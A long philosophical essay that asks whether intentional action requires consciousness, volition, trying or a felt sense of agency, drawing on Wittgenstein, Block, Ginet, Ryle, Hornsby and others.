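# Whether Acting Requires Consciousness, Volition or a Sense of Agency

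## What it would mean for acting to require consciousness

Philosophy of action studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to the agent. A man who kicks a ball does something, but a man whose leg jerks when a doctor taps his knee does not, although his leg moves in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* places this contrast within a wider one. Fire is active towards the log it burns, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that fire does not, and a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle treats what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater, as a further, distinct category.

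An action, in the broad sense, is anything an agent does. An intentional action is one that the agent, under some description, aims at or does for a reason. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, which guides planning and movement. Philosophers disagree about what else an action requires. Some have thought that every action begins with an act of will, others that it includes an effort, a feeling of being the one who acts, or at least some conscious experience. But people drive home while thinking about something else, and it is not obvious that any of these accompanies each turn of the wheel.

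### What is left over

Discussions usually start from a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, and Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as contested, he was asking what makes the movement an action. A sleeper's arm may go up because someone tickles him, but nobody would say he raised it, so raising an arm must involve something that the tickled movement lacks.

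One old answer is a volition, an act of will that produces the movement. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume gave versions of this answer, and volitionists still defend it. Another is trying, which means directing effort, however slight, at doing something, whether or not it succeeds. Most recent philosophers would say that an intention caused the movement. Robert Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, says this answer comes most readily but is "oversimple". Finally, the remainder might be an experience. Wittgenstein himself raised this possibility right after posing the question, when he wondered whether the sensations of movement in his muscles and joints were his willing.

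Wittgenstein seems to have doubted it. In a nearby remark, reprinted in the Will Project's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he imagined a man in a laboratory with his eyes shut and an electric current running through him. The man reports that he is moving his arm up and down, but the arm is still. If that can happen, the feeling of moving does not guarantee that one is moving. The example leaves open whether moving one's arm guarantees a feeling, which is the question that matters here. Wittgenstein also denied that people usually try to raise their arms when they raise them, and he suggested that voluntary movement is marked by an absence of surprise, which is hardly an extra experience.

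Stewart Candlish, in *Das Wollen ist auch nur eine Erfahrung*, complains that readers have taken the question out of this context. In context, it may well express doubt that there is any remainder to find. Robert Jaeger argued for something like this in 1973, and Stephen Yablo sets out the argument in *Semantic Arithmetic*. In arithmetic, a − b is the one number r such that r + b = a. Similarly, for statements, A − B would be the one statement R such that "R and B" is logically equivalent to A. Let A be "I raise my arm" and B be "my arm goes up". Then R could be "I raise my arm" or the weaker "if my arm goes up, I raise it". Since more than one statement meets the condition, Jaeger concluded that the question has a false presupposition and therefore no answer.

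Yablo finds this plausible but incomplete. Taking "snow is cold" away from "snow is cold and white" clearly leaves "snow is white", but several statements pass the test in that case too, including "snow is white if it is cold". So he looks for a further condition, that R should be free of B's content. The arm example resembles another of his, in which taking a thing's being coloured away from its being red leaves nothing definite.

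The colour example also shows that Jaeger's argument does not rule out a necessary condition for acting. Everything red is coloured, even if no separate ingredient turns colour into red. In the same way, every raising of an arm might require an act of will or an experience, even if no ingredient added to the arm's rising would make it a raising.

### Action under a description, and the causal theory

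A woman comes home and flips a switch, turning on the light and alerting a burglar in the next room. According to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern subject, she has performed one action, which is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event is intentional under at least one description. Alvin Goldman preferred to count several actions, with the unintentional ones resulting from the intentional one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports wide agreement that little else depends on how one counts.

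So her ignorance of the burglar is no evidence that she did not act. Anyone who thinks that acting requires awareness of the act must mean awareness of it under a particular description, presumably the one under which it is intentional.

Davidson also laid the groundwork for the standard causal theory, on which a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from her point of view. The woman wants to see, believes that the switch controls the light, forms the intention to flip it, and the intention moves her hand. The words "in the right way" exclude accidents such as that of Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. This wish unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber is awake and may be acutely conscious of what he wants, so a lack of consciousness is not what stops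 this from being an intentional action. Many proposed repairs to the theory appeal instead to guidance, meaning that the agent's states keep steering the movement and would adjust it if circumstances changed.

The usual formulation doesn't mention experience. The entry on agency describes the capacity to act intentionally as a matter of having the right functional organisation, meaning states that would cause the right movements. Davidson went further in 1978 with the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, without thinking about why. Davidson required only that the cook would have reasoned his way to adding the spice if he had been aware of the attitudes behind it. The entry observes that few philosophers would accept that all of our actions might be like this. That seems right, although their reluctance doesn't show that the view is false. If only conscious beings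 can have beliefs and intentions, however, a theory that requires them also requires consciousness, even if it doesn't mention it.

### What "conscious" can mean

Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept", and his distinction between two of the kinds it covers, phenomenal and access consciousness, has become standard. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain or the smell of coffee. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Daniel Stoljar quotes this 1995 definition in *In Praise of Poise*.

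*Some Concepts of Consciousness*, Block's revised version of the paper, gives cases in which the two might separate. In one, someone in an intense conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. Block describes this person as having experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He also imagines the reverse case, a patient with damage to the visual brain who finds himself knowing that there is a horizontal line in front of him, and can reason from this, but has no visual experience of the line. As far as anyone knows, no such patient exists.

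Block defined access consciousness partly in terms of the rational control of action. The claim that intentional action requires access consciousness is therefore nearly true by definition, at least for actions the agent controls by reasoning. This does not support the much stronger claim that intentional action requires experience.

The word "consciousness" is also commonly used for two other things. One is self-consciousness, which Block defines as having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself. Chimpanzees often wipe off a spot of paint that they see on their foreheads in a mirror, while dogs at first treat their reflections as strangers. Block thinks nobody should conclude from this that dogs feel no pain, and it would be just as odd to conclude that they never act. The other is knowing what one is doing. Anscombe held that people know their own intentional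 actions without observation or inference. A person might have such knowledge without any special feeling of acting. Davidson did not accept that intentional action always requires this knowledge.

### Four claims, and how to read them

With these distinctions in hand, "acting requires consciousness" breaks up into separate claims, two of which are not about experience at all.

- Acting requires volition: there is no action without an act of will from which the movement comes.
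- Acting requires trying: there is no action unless the agent directs some effort at doing something, felt or unfelt.
- Acting requires a sense of agency: there is no action unless the agent experiences herself as producing or controlling it.
- Acting requires phenomenal consciousness: there is no action unless there is something it is like to be the agent, or to be in some state involved in the act.

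A woman absorbed in a novel turns a page. Her fingers find the corner, take a single sheet, and let go when the page lies flat. She makes a small effort to turn it, so her case is consistent with the claim that acting requires trying. But if she experiences only the story and nothing of her hand, and turning the page is still something she does, then acting does not require a sense of agency. It may still require phenomenal consciousness, since she is experiencing the story. When she finds herself on the next page, she will conclude that she turned it, but this judgement of agency is a belief formed afterwards and does not show that she felt herself turning it at the time.

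Whether she performed a volition depends on what volitions are. Some volitionists identify willing with trying, and on their view she performed one. If a volition is more like a choice, it is much less clear that she performed one.

A sense of agency is an experience, so anyone who thinks acting requires it must also think acting requires phenomenal consciousness, but someone could require consciousness without requiring a sense of agency. Requiring volition or trying does not entail requiring experience unless an act of will or an effort has to be felt, which needs a separate argument. A philosophical zombie, an imagined duplicate of a person that functions identically but has no experience, poses the same problem for that argument.

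Each claim also has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form requires every action to come with the condition in question. The weaker form places the requirement on the agent, so that a being that never met the condition could not act, but a being that sometimes meets it can also act without it. Jacob Berger, in *Kinds of Consciousness*, describes a related difference in ordinary talk, where "conscious" sometimes applies to a creature that is awake and responsive and sometimes to one of its mental states. Davidson's cook suggests a position between the stronger and weaker forms, on which the attitudes behind each act need not be conscious, but the agent must be able to become aware of them.

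The woman with the novel is at most a counterexample to a requirement on each act. Psychologists cannot refute the requirement on the agent by collecting more unnoticed actions from people who are conscious for most of the day. They would need to find something that acts and never experiences anything.

A requirement may also be conceptual, so that nothing could count as acting without the condition, or it may be a fact about human brains. Block points out, for a different purpose, that the conduction of heat and the conduction of electricity go together because free electrons carry both, but that the correlation breaks down at extremely high temperatures. Consciousness and flexible action might go together in people for some comparable reason, and we would learn little from this about what acting is. A coherent imaginary case of action without experience would refute only the conceptual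 requirement, while a real human case would refute both.

### An itch during a conversation

A man scratches his forearm while deep in an argument with a friend. His fingers go to the right spot, press harder where that helps, and stop when the itch fades. A minute later he could not report having done it.

The scratch easily meets the requirement if acting requires trying, but probably fails it if each act requires a sense of agency. A defender of the second requirement could reply that the man faintly experienced scratching and forgot it at once. His later silence cannot settle this, because we would expect it on either account. Even if he lacked a sense of agency, the scratch need not have felt foreign to him. The British Psychological Society reports a suggestion by Cheyne, Carriere and Smilek (2009) that automatic actions feel alien only when they continue in open conflict with something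 else the person consciously intends.

Whether the man meets a requirement of phenomenal consciousness depends on what he has to experience. If any experience at the time will do, he meets it, because he is experiencing the argument. If he must experience the itch that drives his hand, the case resembles Block's drill, and he may have felt the itch all along without having access to it. If he must experience the scratching itself, he may well not meet the requirement. The result for access consciousness also depends on the definition. If his friend had asked what he was doing with his hand, he could arguably have answered straight away, which would make the information "poised" in Block's 1995 sense. But Block's revised definition requires that the content actually be broadcast for use in reasoning and control, and during the argument it was not.

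If we read the claims about phenomenal consciousness and the sense of agency as requirements on the agent, the man meets them, because he has experiences and often feels himself acting.

Someone who wants to keep a strict requirement on each act can deny that the scratch was an action. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action leaves some room for this. It separates unconscious or involuntary behaviour from goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, and both from intentional action, and the scratch might belong in one of the first two categories. The causal theory also has some trouble explaining the scratch. Its defenders usually explain automatic movements as routines that serve a larger plan, as when a driver changes gear on the way to work, but the scratch serves no larger plan. They would have to say that an unnoticed desire to relieve the itch caused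 the scratch.

Christoph Lumer (2017) describes it as a discovery of psychology that people perform most of their supposed actions automatically, without a conscious intention to start and sustain them. If that is even roughly right, a strict consciousness requirement on each act would exclude much of what people ordinarily do in a day. Defenders of the requirement would also have to explain why finger movements that search, adjust and stop belong in the same category as a knee-jerk reflex.

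## Volitions: whether every action begins with an act of will

Volitionists hold that the man who scratched his arm during an argument performed an act of will, even though he was thinking about the argument. They disagree about what such an act is. Acting depends on consciousness if the act of will is part of his experience, but if it is whatever in him puts the desire to scratch into effect, it might happen without his feeling anything.

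### From Locke to Prichard

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke described the will as a power to call up an idea or set it aside, and to prefer the motion of a part of the body to its rest. A volition is an exercise of this power. According to *Locke on the Freedom to Will* (2000), it is a mental action directed at another action, mental or bodily. Locke insisted that willing differs from desiring, but he changed his mind about what determines the will. He first said it was the greater good in view, then, after criticism from his friend William Molyneux, the uneasiness of some want (*Locke On Freedom*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

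Locke sometimes called a volition a command of the mind, which leads to a regress. Obeying a command requires acting voluntarily. If willing is giving oneself an order, then carrying out the order takes a second willing, which is another order, and so on.

In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume used "the will" to mean only "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. He counted it among the immediate effects of pleasure and pain, so for him it has ordinary causes. His definition rules out unfelt volitions, but because it covers only what we start knowingly, it doesn't imply that a man who scratches without noticing has had the impression.

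H. A. Prichard went further in *Moral Obligation* (1949) and argued that to act is really to will. He reasoned that an action is an activity. A man who moves his hand causes a movement, but causing a change is not itself an activity, although it may require one, so the man's activity must be something else. Prichard took it to be a mental activity and thought "willing" was the word for it. The man is dimly aware of it as he acts and can become more clearly aware of it by reflecting. On this view, the movement of the hand is only an effect. If a man's hand is numb with cold and he wills it to move, he does the same sort of thing as someone whose hand moves, even if we wouldn't ordinarily call it an action.

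Prichard held that we will changes, such as a movement of the hand, and never actions. If actions are willings, then willing an action would mean willing a willing, and that second willing would need another willing as its object, and so on without end. The change need not be in one's own body. A man can will a table to slide towards him, and a spectator at a football match may will a player to run faster.

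Prichard held that willing is indefinable and is not a form of desire. It requires a desire to will the change, but not necessarily a desire for the change itself. A golfer, he said, wants to cause the ball to fall into the hole, not just for it to be there regardless of how it gets there. Prichard admitted that he could not explain how anyone could will anything for the first time. We want to will something because we think that willing it might bring about something else we want, and we could have learned this only by willing it before.

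His argument depends mostly on the premise that causing a change is not an activity, which isn't obvious. *Action and volition*, an Edinburgh thesis, rejects his claim that acting is the same as willing. It treats actions as causings that include both a volition and its effects, so the arm's going up is part of raising it, as most people would suppose.

### McCann, Ginet and Lowe

Volitions lost favour after Gilbert Ryle attacked them in 1949, but interest revived in the 1970s. *Intention and Volition* (Zhu 2004) lists Hugh McCann, Carl Ginet and E. J. Lowe among the philosophers who have defended them since. All three treat the volition as only part of an ordinary bodily action.

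McCann looks for the action by which we do everything else, and concludes that it is volition. We open a door by pushing it, and push it by exerting our arms. According to Metapsychology's review of his 1998 book, *The Works of Agency*, he thinks that treating exertions as basic threatens a regress, but that willing does not, because it is a kind of thought. He holds that anyone who wills to exert a limb also intends to, and that the willing is the act that carries out the intention. Unlike a desire, willing is something the agent does. McCann denies that intentions cause actions, and he holds the libertarian view that earlier events determine neither the forming of an intention nor its execution.

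In Lowe's account, a volition is directed at an action, such as raising one's arm, rather than at a change, as in Prichard's. It causes the arm to rise but not the raising, because it is part of the raising and no event can cause something it is part of. Lowe likens willing to trying, which also avoids the problem about inner commands. As for what causes the volition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him and Ginet with philosophers who think an agent can start an action for no reason and without prior intent. On such a view, desires and intentions may influence the will, even strongly, but the agent's power to act does not consist in being moved by them.

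Ginet (2005) gives the most detailed of these accounts in *Volition*. He says that at any moment one wills to exert a certain force in a certain direction with some part of the body. The content of a volition also refers to the volition itself. For example, I will that this very willing cause my arm to push. On his account, willing does not involve planning ahead, "not even a little bit". A swimmer can decide all at once to do another length, but she has to will the exertions from moment to moment, following her intention as a driver steers along a road.

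Ginet separates volition from desire and intention with an example. Suppose he is sure his arm is paralysed, and he tries to move it only to find out what it is like to fail. He doesn't want or intend to exert any force with the arm, but he wills it. If he is wrong about the paralysis, he will exert force voluntarily but not intentionally.

The reference to "this very willing" looks like a mistake. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), objects to John Searle's similar proposal about intentions, arguing that children can intend to raise their hands before they have the concept of an intention. Ginet's account similarly requires a toddler reaching for a cup to will something about her own willing. He could probably drop this part of his theory.

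### Ginet's volition as an experience

Ginet (1990) holds that every action has a simple mental act, such as a volition, at its core. He says such acts are marked by an "actish phenomenal quality", meaning that it seems to the person that she is making the act happen.

He finds this quality by breaking the experience of moving into parts. When he thrusts his arm upwards he feels the arm exerting force, and he could feel exactly this even if the arm's motion had nothing to do with his will. The ordinary experience has a further part, which is missing when a tap below the knee makes his leg jerk. This part can also occur alone, as when a man seems to himself to be pushing with an arm he can't feel. It is the volition, and it makes the exertion seem voluntary. It belongs to the experience of exertion and does not come first and cause the rest.

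Volitionism of this kind implies that every action contains an experience, because it holds that every action contains a volition and that nothing counts as a volition unless it has a felt quality. The experience it requires is very close to a sense of agency. For Ginet, the felt activity is the willing itself, not a sign of some process of willing that might go on without it. David Woodruff Smith, writing about an ordinary walk, likewise makes volition a foundational part of walking consciously, and adds that he is "neither robot nor zombie".

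The man who scratches must then have felt, however faintly, that he was moving his fingers. Ginet thinks people do feel this even when they pay no attention. He argues that if he had taken a much longer step on a walk, his experience would have been different, whether or not he was attending to it. But a longer step also feels different in the muscles and joints, so the perceptual part of the experience could account for the whole difference. Ginet needs the other part to be there too.

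Closer introspection may not show whether every action involves a volition, because the act of checking could produce one. Audi describes slicing meat on automatic pilot until someone asks whether he is trying to slice it thin, at which point he may begin to will the knife along and become conscious of an effort. Philosophers who accept that there is some irreducible experience of willing also disagree about what it is. Uriah Kriegel takes its core to be deciding and then trying, but Shepherd (2016) rejects that description in *Kriegel on the Phenomenology of Action*. Ginet concedes that the volitional part of the experience would be more conspicuous if it were absent than it is when present. That is plausible, but it makes it very hard to confirm by introspection that the quality accompanies every action.

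### Volitions that nobody feels

Larry Davis proposed a different sort of volition in 1979. As Ginet reports it, Davis's volition is a subconscious process that we identify by its effects, which are the bodily exertion and the agent's belief that she is acting. Theorists posit it to explain these effects, and the agent need not be aware of it. The same man scratching his arm can have such volitions without any feeling of moving his fingers, and Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity begins before people report deciding to move would not count against Davis's view.

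Other philosophers have used the word "volition" for mental states they already recognised. Alvin Goldman meant an occurrent desire, one that is active at the time, and Wilfrid Sellars meant an occurrent intention or decision. Ginet says he means neither, since a desire isn't an action and a decision is already an intention.

Davis doesn't have to find a feeling in every action, because his volitions need not be felt. But he can't support his view, as Ginet can, by inviting readers to notice their own volitions. He has to show that volitions explain something that desires, intentions and attempts don't.

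### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, thought volitions were a myth. His best-known argument takes the volitionist's account of what makes an action voluntary and applies it to volitions themselves:

1. An operation is voluntary only if it issues from a volition. This must hold for mental operations as well as bodily ones, because people can also think resolutely or imagine wickedly.
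2. A volition is itself a mental operation, and so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
3. If it is involuntary, then a man who wills to pull a trigger can't help willing it, and it would be absurd to call his pulling the trigger voluntary.
4. If it is voluntary, it must issue from an earlier volition, which must issue from one earlier still, without end.

Ryle concluded that either answer is absurd. He anticipated the objection that the second premise is false because "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to volitions, just as they don't apply to numbers. He answered that "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably wouldn't apply to volitions either, which would be a problem for moralists who base their systems on the will.

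Volitionists usually reply by rejecting the first premise. They hold that bodily movements need a volition to make them voluntary, but that volitions are acts in their own right and need nothing further, just as salt makes soup salty without having to be salted itself. McCann's claim that willing can be basic is a reply of this kind. Ginet's actish quality serves the same purpose, since this felt character belongs to the volition itself and doesn't have to come from anything else.

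This does stop the regress, but calling volitions acts doesn't tell us how the agent controls them. If nothing causes a volition, it is hard to see how the agent controls it. Even if it seems to her that she is making it happen, that doesn't settle the matter, since people can seem to control things they don't control. If her desires and intentions cause the volition, then they supply the control, and a causal theorist will ask why they couldn't have caused the movement without a volition. Timothy O'Connor answers that the agent herself, and no event in her, causes the first part of her action. That gives control a source, but it is not clear that it explains how she exercises it.

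Ryle also complained that nobody ever reports volitions. Novelists describe their characters' qualms and grimaces but never their volitions, and people who believe in volitions can't say how many they perform in reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. This is a weak objection to Davis, who holds that volitions are not conscious. Ginet can answer that willing is a continuous activity whose content keeps changing, so asking how many volitions occur is like asking how many steerings it takes to drive to work.

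Ryle thought we can tell voluntary actions from involuntary ones without looking for inner episodes. If a boy ties a granny knot, we decide whether it was his fault by finding out whether he knew how to tie a reef knot and whether anything, such as numb fingers, prevented him. This doesn't tell us what makes tying a knot something he did, which volitions were also supposed to explain.

### Whether intention and trying are enough

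In *The Intention/Volition Debate* (1992), Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele argue that intention, trying and information feedback together fill the major roles that philosophers have given to volition. When a woman reaches for a glass, her intention starts and sustains the movement, and information about where her hand is lets her correct it. If her arm is numb with cold and stays still, we can say that she tried. Neither case seems to require a separate act of will.

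They use "trying" to mean an event or process that has some action as its goal and that an intention initiates and normally sustains, not an inner push that precedes the movement. When the woman succeeds, her trying to pick up the glass just is her picking it up. To explain why the right movement follows a volition, Ginet requires a standing mechanism in the body that makes exertions match what the agent wills. They point out that a theory could just as well use such a mechanism to match movements to intentions about what to do now.

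A volitionist can reply that the three don't cover every case. In Ginet's example of the supposedly paralysed arm, the man wills to exert the arm without intending to. Adams and Mele could say that he intends to try, which seems right, since he wanted to find out what trying would be like. A purely spontaneous exertion, with no desire or intention even to try, would be a counterexample to their account, but it is much less clear that such exertions occur. If someone flings out an arm without any intention at all, many people would hesitate to say that she did it.

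In reply, Zhu defends volition as an executive process. He draws on Searle's idea that there are gaps between deliberating, deciding and carrying an action through, and on psychologists' studies of absent-minded slips, in which people do something other than what they meant to do. Such slips show that intending to do something is not enough to get it done, but Adams and Mele never claimed otherwise. An intention that fails to guide the person's movements could explain a slip without any missing act of will.

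Their argument is based on theoretical economy, so it is mainly an objection to volitions that theorists posit to explain behaviour. Ginet believes there is an experience of willing, and there could be one even if intentions can explain the movement. He would still have to show that the experience is present in every action.

Some volitionists have turned to trying itself for support, and Cleveland, in *Act descriptions basic actions trying*, calls the result "new-wave volitionism".

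### Moore and the criminal law's voluntary act

Criminal liability ordinarily requires a voluntary act. In *Act and Crime* (1993), the legal philosopher Michael Moore interpreted this requirement to mean that a volition must directly cause a bodily movement. A volition, for Moore, is just a "bare" intention, the last in a chain. Its object is the simplest bodily movement that the agent knows how to make. For example, a gunman may want revenge and intend to kill his enemy, and these states lead to a volition that his finger move.

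Moore's volitions need not be conscious. He thinks people are aware of them while learning a skill, when they have to will each movement, and that this awareness fades with practice while the volitions remain. So a practised gunman who never attends to his finger still acts voluntarily when he pulls the trigger. Moore can also answer Ryle's remark that no jury asks for evidence of a volition, because juries do hear evidence of people's intentions, and on his theory volitions are among those intentions.

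Audi doubts that volitions remain once an action has become habitual. A shovel may be necessary to drain a waterlogged yard, but once someone has dug the trenches, the water runs through them without it. Similarly, volitions may be needed to form a habit but not to act on it. Audi also gives examples of intentional action that apparently need no volition. In one, Mary intends to drop a key down a stairwell to someone waiting below. She watches it swing and lets go when she sees it come to rest above the person's hands. Seeing this seems to be enough to trigger the release.

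Moore also argues that we need volitions to resolve conflicts among our desires. Audi replies that we would still want to know why the agent formed a volition in favour of one desire and not the other, and the likely answer is that other thoughts or desires had already resolved the conflict. This seems correct, but Moore can still say that a volition triggers movement, which may be all that the criminal law needs from his theory. Audi suggests that Moore would do better to call it a trying, since Audi thinks that an intention is a state and a trigger has to be an event.

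### A being without experience

Ginet has to say that a philosophical zombie that flips a switch does not flip it in the sense that a person would, because it has no volition. By Hume's definition, the zombie has no will either. Prichard's position is harder to determine. He thought that we are at least dimly aware of willing when we act, but he might have allowed that this awareness is only how we know about the willing.

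If Ginet is right, nothing the zombie does is an action, even if it plans a holiday, argues or catches a falling cup. He can accept that, but his account gives no independent reason to think that acting requires experience, since he defined volitions as experiences. Anyone who thinks the zombie caught the cup will take the example as evidence against the definition.

Davis and Moore should say that the zombie acts, because a functional duplicate of a person has whatever process causes the person's movements. Its lack of feeling makes no difference unless a being without experience cannot have beliefs and intentions. That exception matters because a volition causes a belief on Davis's account and is an intention on Moore's.

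For McCann, willing is a kind of thought, so a zombie's ability to act depends on whether something without experience could have that kind of thought. For Lowe, it depends on whether a zombie could have the power to start an action spontaneously. The ideas of a basic thought and a spontaneous power don't imply that either must be felt, so without a further argument connecting the will to consciousness, neither philosopher can rule out a zombie that acts.

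## Trying: whether every action contains it and whether it must be felt

People often talk about trying to open a jar or catch a train, but few outside philosophy have heard of volitions. In 1980, Brian O'Shaughnessy in *The Will* and Jennifer Hornsby in *Actions* argued that people try to do whatever they do intentionally, even something as easy as bending a finger. It is much harder to show that people also feel themselves trying whenever they act intentionally.

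### The doubtful onlooker

Suppose a woman is about to lift a kettle. Her neighbour last saw her with her arm in a sling and doesn't know that it has healed, so he remarks that she is going to try to lift it. She lifts it easily. O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby's argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The neighbour's remark was true. He doesn't have to take it back when she succeeds.
2. Whether she tried depends on her and what she did, and his doubts made no difference to that.
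3. So she would have tried to lift the kettle even if nobody had doubted her.
4. Someone could have similar doubts about any intentional action.
5. So whoever does something intentionally tries to do it.

If her arm had still been weak and the kettle had stayed on the stove, everyone would agree that she had tried. A critic who calls the neighbour's remark reasonable but false must then hold that whether she was trying as her hand closed on the handle depended on what happened a second later. It is more natural to say that she was trying either way.

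The argument covers only what people do intentionally. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman, 2022) gives the example of a pacifist whose speech against a revolution enrages the crowd and starts a war. He isn't trying to start one. But if Anscombe and Davidson are right that starting the war and giving the speech are a single action, he is trying to do something in performing it.

The usual objection to the claim that every action involves trying is that "she tried to lift the kettle" is an odd thing to say about a healthy woman. Wittgenstein is the best-known source of the view that we don't try to do what we know we will succeed in doing. Paul Grice answered the objection in lectures he gave in 1967, and most philosophers now accept his answer. A speaker who says only that she tried, when he could have said that she lifted it, suggests that she failed or had difficulty. Similarly,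 "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but it isn't false if they have all gone. The speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradicting himself by saying that she tried and of course she managed it.

Holguín and Lederman also argue from what people know about their own abilities. Someone who knows that he can raise his arm often knows that he would succeed if he tried. Trying must therefore be compatible with knowing that one will succeed. They think the same reasoning shows that trying is compatible with making no effort at all.

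This is harder to reconcile with remarks like "I can beat him at tennis without even trying". They do not decide whether to explain such remarks as Grice would or to say that "try" has more than one meaning. The choice affects the argument because, if the meaning of "try" varies with context, the neighbour's sentence could be true when he says it but false if the woman said it. They prefer to use a minimal sense of the word, "pure trying", which applies whenever any stricter sense does. The argument works with this sense, but trying is then a very weak condition, and the argument gives no reason to expect a feeling of strain in every action.

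### Landry's patient

People can also try to move without moving. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, quotes a doctor named Landry on a patient who had lost the feeling in his limbs. With his eyes open, the man could easily touch his thumb to each finger, but with his eyes closed the thumb met the finger only by chance. If the doctor prevented an intended movement, the man didn't notice and supposed that the limb had gone where he meant to put it. James also quotes Adolf Strümpell on a boy whose only working senses were his right eye and his left ear. The boy thought he was opening and closing his hand while someone held his fingers still.

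Philosophers usually add that the patient was surprised, when he opened his eyes, to find that his limb had not moved. The passage in James reports only the false belief. The surprise appears in Ruben's retelling in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*. He argues that the patient must have tried to move his arm, because a man who had merely intended to move it wouldn't be surprised to find it still. People often fail to act on their intentions, he notes, through weakness of will or inertia. The false belief supports nearly the same argument, since we still have to explain why the man thought he had moved.

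Landry's patient may only have believed that he had tried. Ruben rejects this possibility because he holds that anyone who believes he has tried to do something has tried to do it. He doesn't defend the principle in that paper, but challenges doubters to explain how a rational person could make such a mistake, which mostly shifts the burden of proof. Still, the simplest explanation is surely that the patient tried, because he could move on request when nobody interfered.

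The case shows that someone can try to move without making the movement and without any sensation from the limb. It does not show that trying can occur with no bodily effect, because the muscles contract in cases like this, as Ruben acknowledges. Amputees are similar. *The Consciousness of Lost Limbs*, by James, draws on information from 185 amputees, gathered mostly by questionnaire. About a hundred said they could wiggle the toes of a missing foot at will, and about fifty said they couldn't. When the amputees willed the toes to move, muscles in the stump almost always contracted. James also mentions rare cases in which even trying seemed to have become impossible. In total paralysis, by contrast, a person may try to move and produce only activity in the brain and nerves.

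### What a trying is

Hornsby thinks that tryings are events inside the body. She points out that "move" has two uses, as in "he moved his arm" and "his arm moved." "His arm went up" doesn't answer "What did he do?", so the action must be his moving the arm. She identifies this with his trying, which causes the arm to go up. On her view, Landry's patient did the same sort of thing as anyone else, and only the usual effect was missing. Her view also implies that all actions take place inside the body, where nobody can see them.

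In *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, Steward (2001) accepts that all actions are tryings but rejects Hornsby's conclusion that they occur inside the body. She argues that we see people raise their arms, just as we see the sun melt the ice, and that Hornsby has confused the cause of an arm's rising with the agent's causing it to rise. The cause may well be in the brain, but the action is the causing, and we have no reason to locate that inside the body. Steward also draws on Hornsby's own later argument that if we list everything that happens when Peter switches on a kettle, from the firing of neurons to the heating of the element, no further research will show which part of the list is his action.

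Timothy Cleveland, who wrote the dissertation *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), holds that a trying is a bodily movement the agent performs. The woman's trying to lift the kettle is the same event as her lifting it, described in a way that leaves open whether she succeeded. This view needs no inner act of will, but it has difficulty accounting for people who try and do not move. Cleveland answers that even a paralysed man performs a movement and intends it to raise his arm. According to Ruben, Cleveland means activity in the man's brain. The man needn't know what this activity is, because people can have intentions about things they can't identify.

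Ruben replies that activity in the man's brain is not something he does. We might say that a woman who moves her arm fires some neurons, much as she alerts a burglar by flipping a switch, but only because she is doing something else intentionally. The paralysed man is doing nothing else. Ruben's reply seems right, and in any case a theory that identifies the man's trying with an event in his brain is hard to distinguish from Hornsby's.

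Ruben has another argument against Cleveland. Suppose a man can stop a flood only by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice. He tries once to stop it but performs three actions, and one trying can't be identical to each of three different things. Ruben thinks it can't be their sum either, because a sum with a part missing is a different sum, whereas Edmund Hillary's attempt on Everest would have been the same attempt if he had left out one part of his route. This probably doesn't refute Cleveland's view, because the same puzzle arises about stopping the flood, which is also one thing the man does by doing three others.

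A trying may not be a separate item. Ruben accepts neither Hornsby's view nor Cleveland's, and says his own is close to, or at least consistent with, Gideon Yaffe's in *Attempts* (2010). For Yaffe, to try is to be moved and guided by an intention, which involves no special mental state besides the intention. The woman's intention guides her arm to the kettle, while the paralysed man's intention also has effects in him, but they don't reach his arm.

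An example from Holguín and Lederman is a problem for this. A man pushes as hard as he can against a brick wall to show a company's shareholders that it won't fall over. He is certain that it won't, and he has no intention of knocking it down. But the demonstration requires him to try to knock it down, because it would be a fraud if he were only pretending. Adams and Mele, among others, deny that someone in his position is really trying. Yaffe could perhaps say that the man is guided by an intention to push with all his strength, but Yaffe would then have to explain why this counts as trying to push the wall over.

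None of these accounts implies that trying has to be felt. A brain event or a hand movement can happen without the person feeling it, and an intention can presumably guide someone whose mind is on other things.

### Idle movements of the tongue

O'Shaughnessy thought that people also try when they perform what he called sub-intentional acts. For example, a man who is reading may notice that he has been moving his tongue around in his mouth. He had no reason to do it, didn't intend to and was unaware of it until then. But unlike his heartbeat, the movement seems to be something he was doing, and he can stop it at once.

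If the tongue movement is an action, it is a counterexample to Davidson's view that an action must be intentional under some description. Steward has since used such acts to argue that the causal theory ties agency too closely to beliefs, desires and intentions, when what matters is that the agent is moving her own body. A defender of the causal theory can reply that the tongue movement is not an action, or that some unnoticed desire caused it. Neither reply is absurd, but it is hard to say what the desire would be for, other than to move the tongue.

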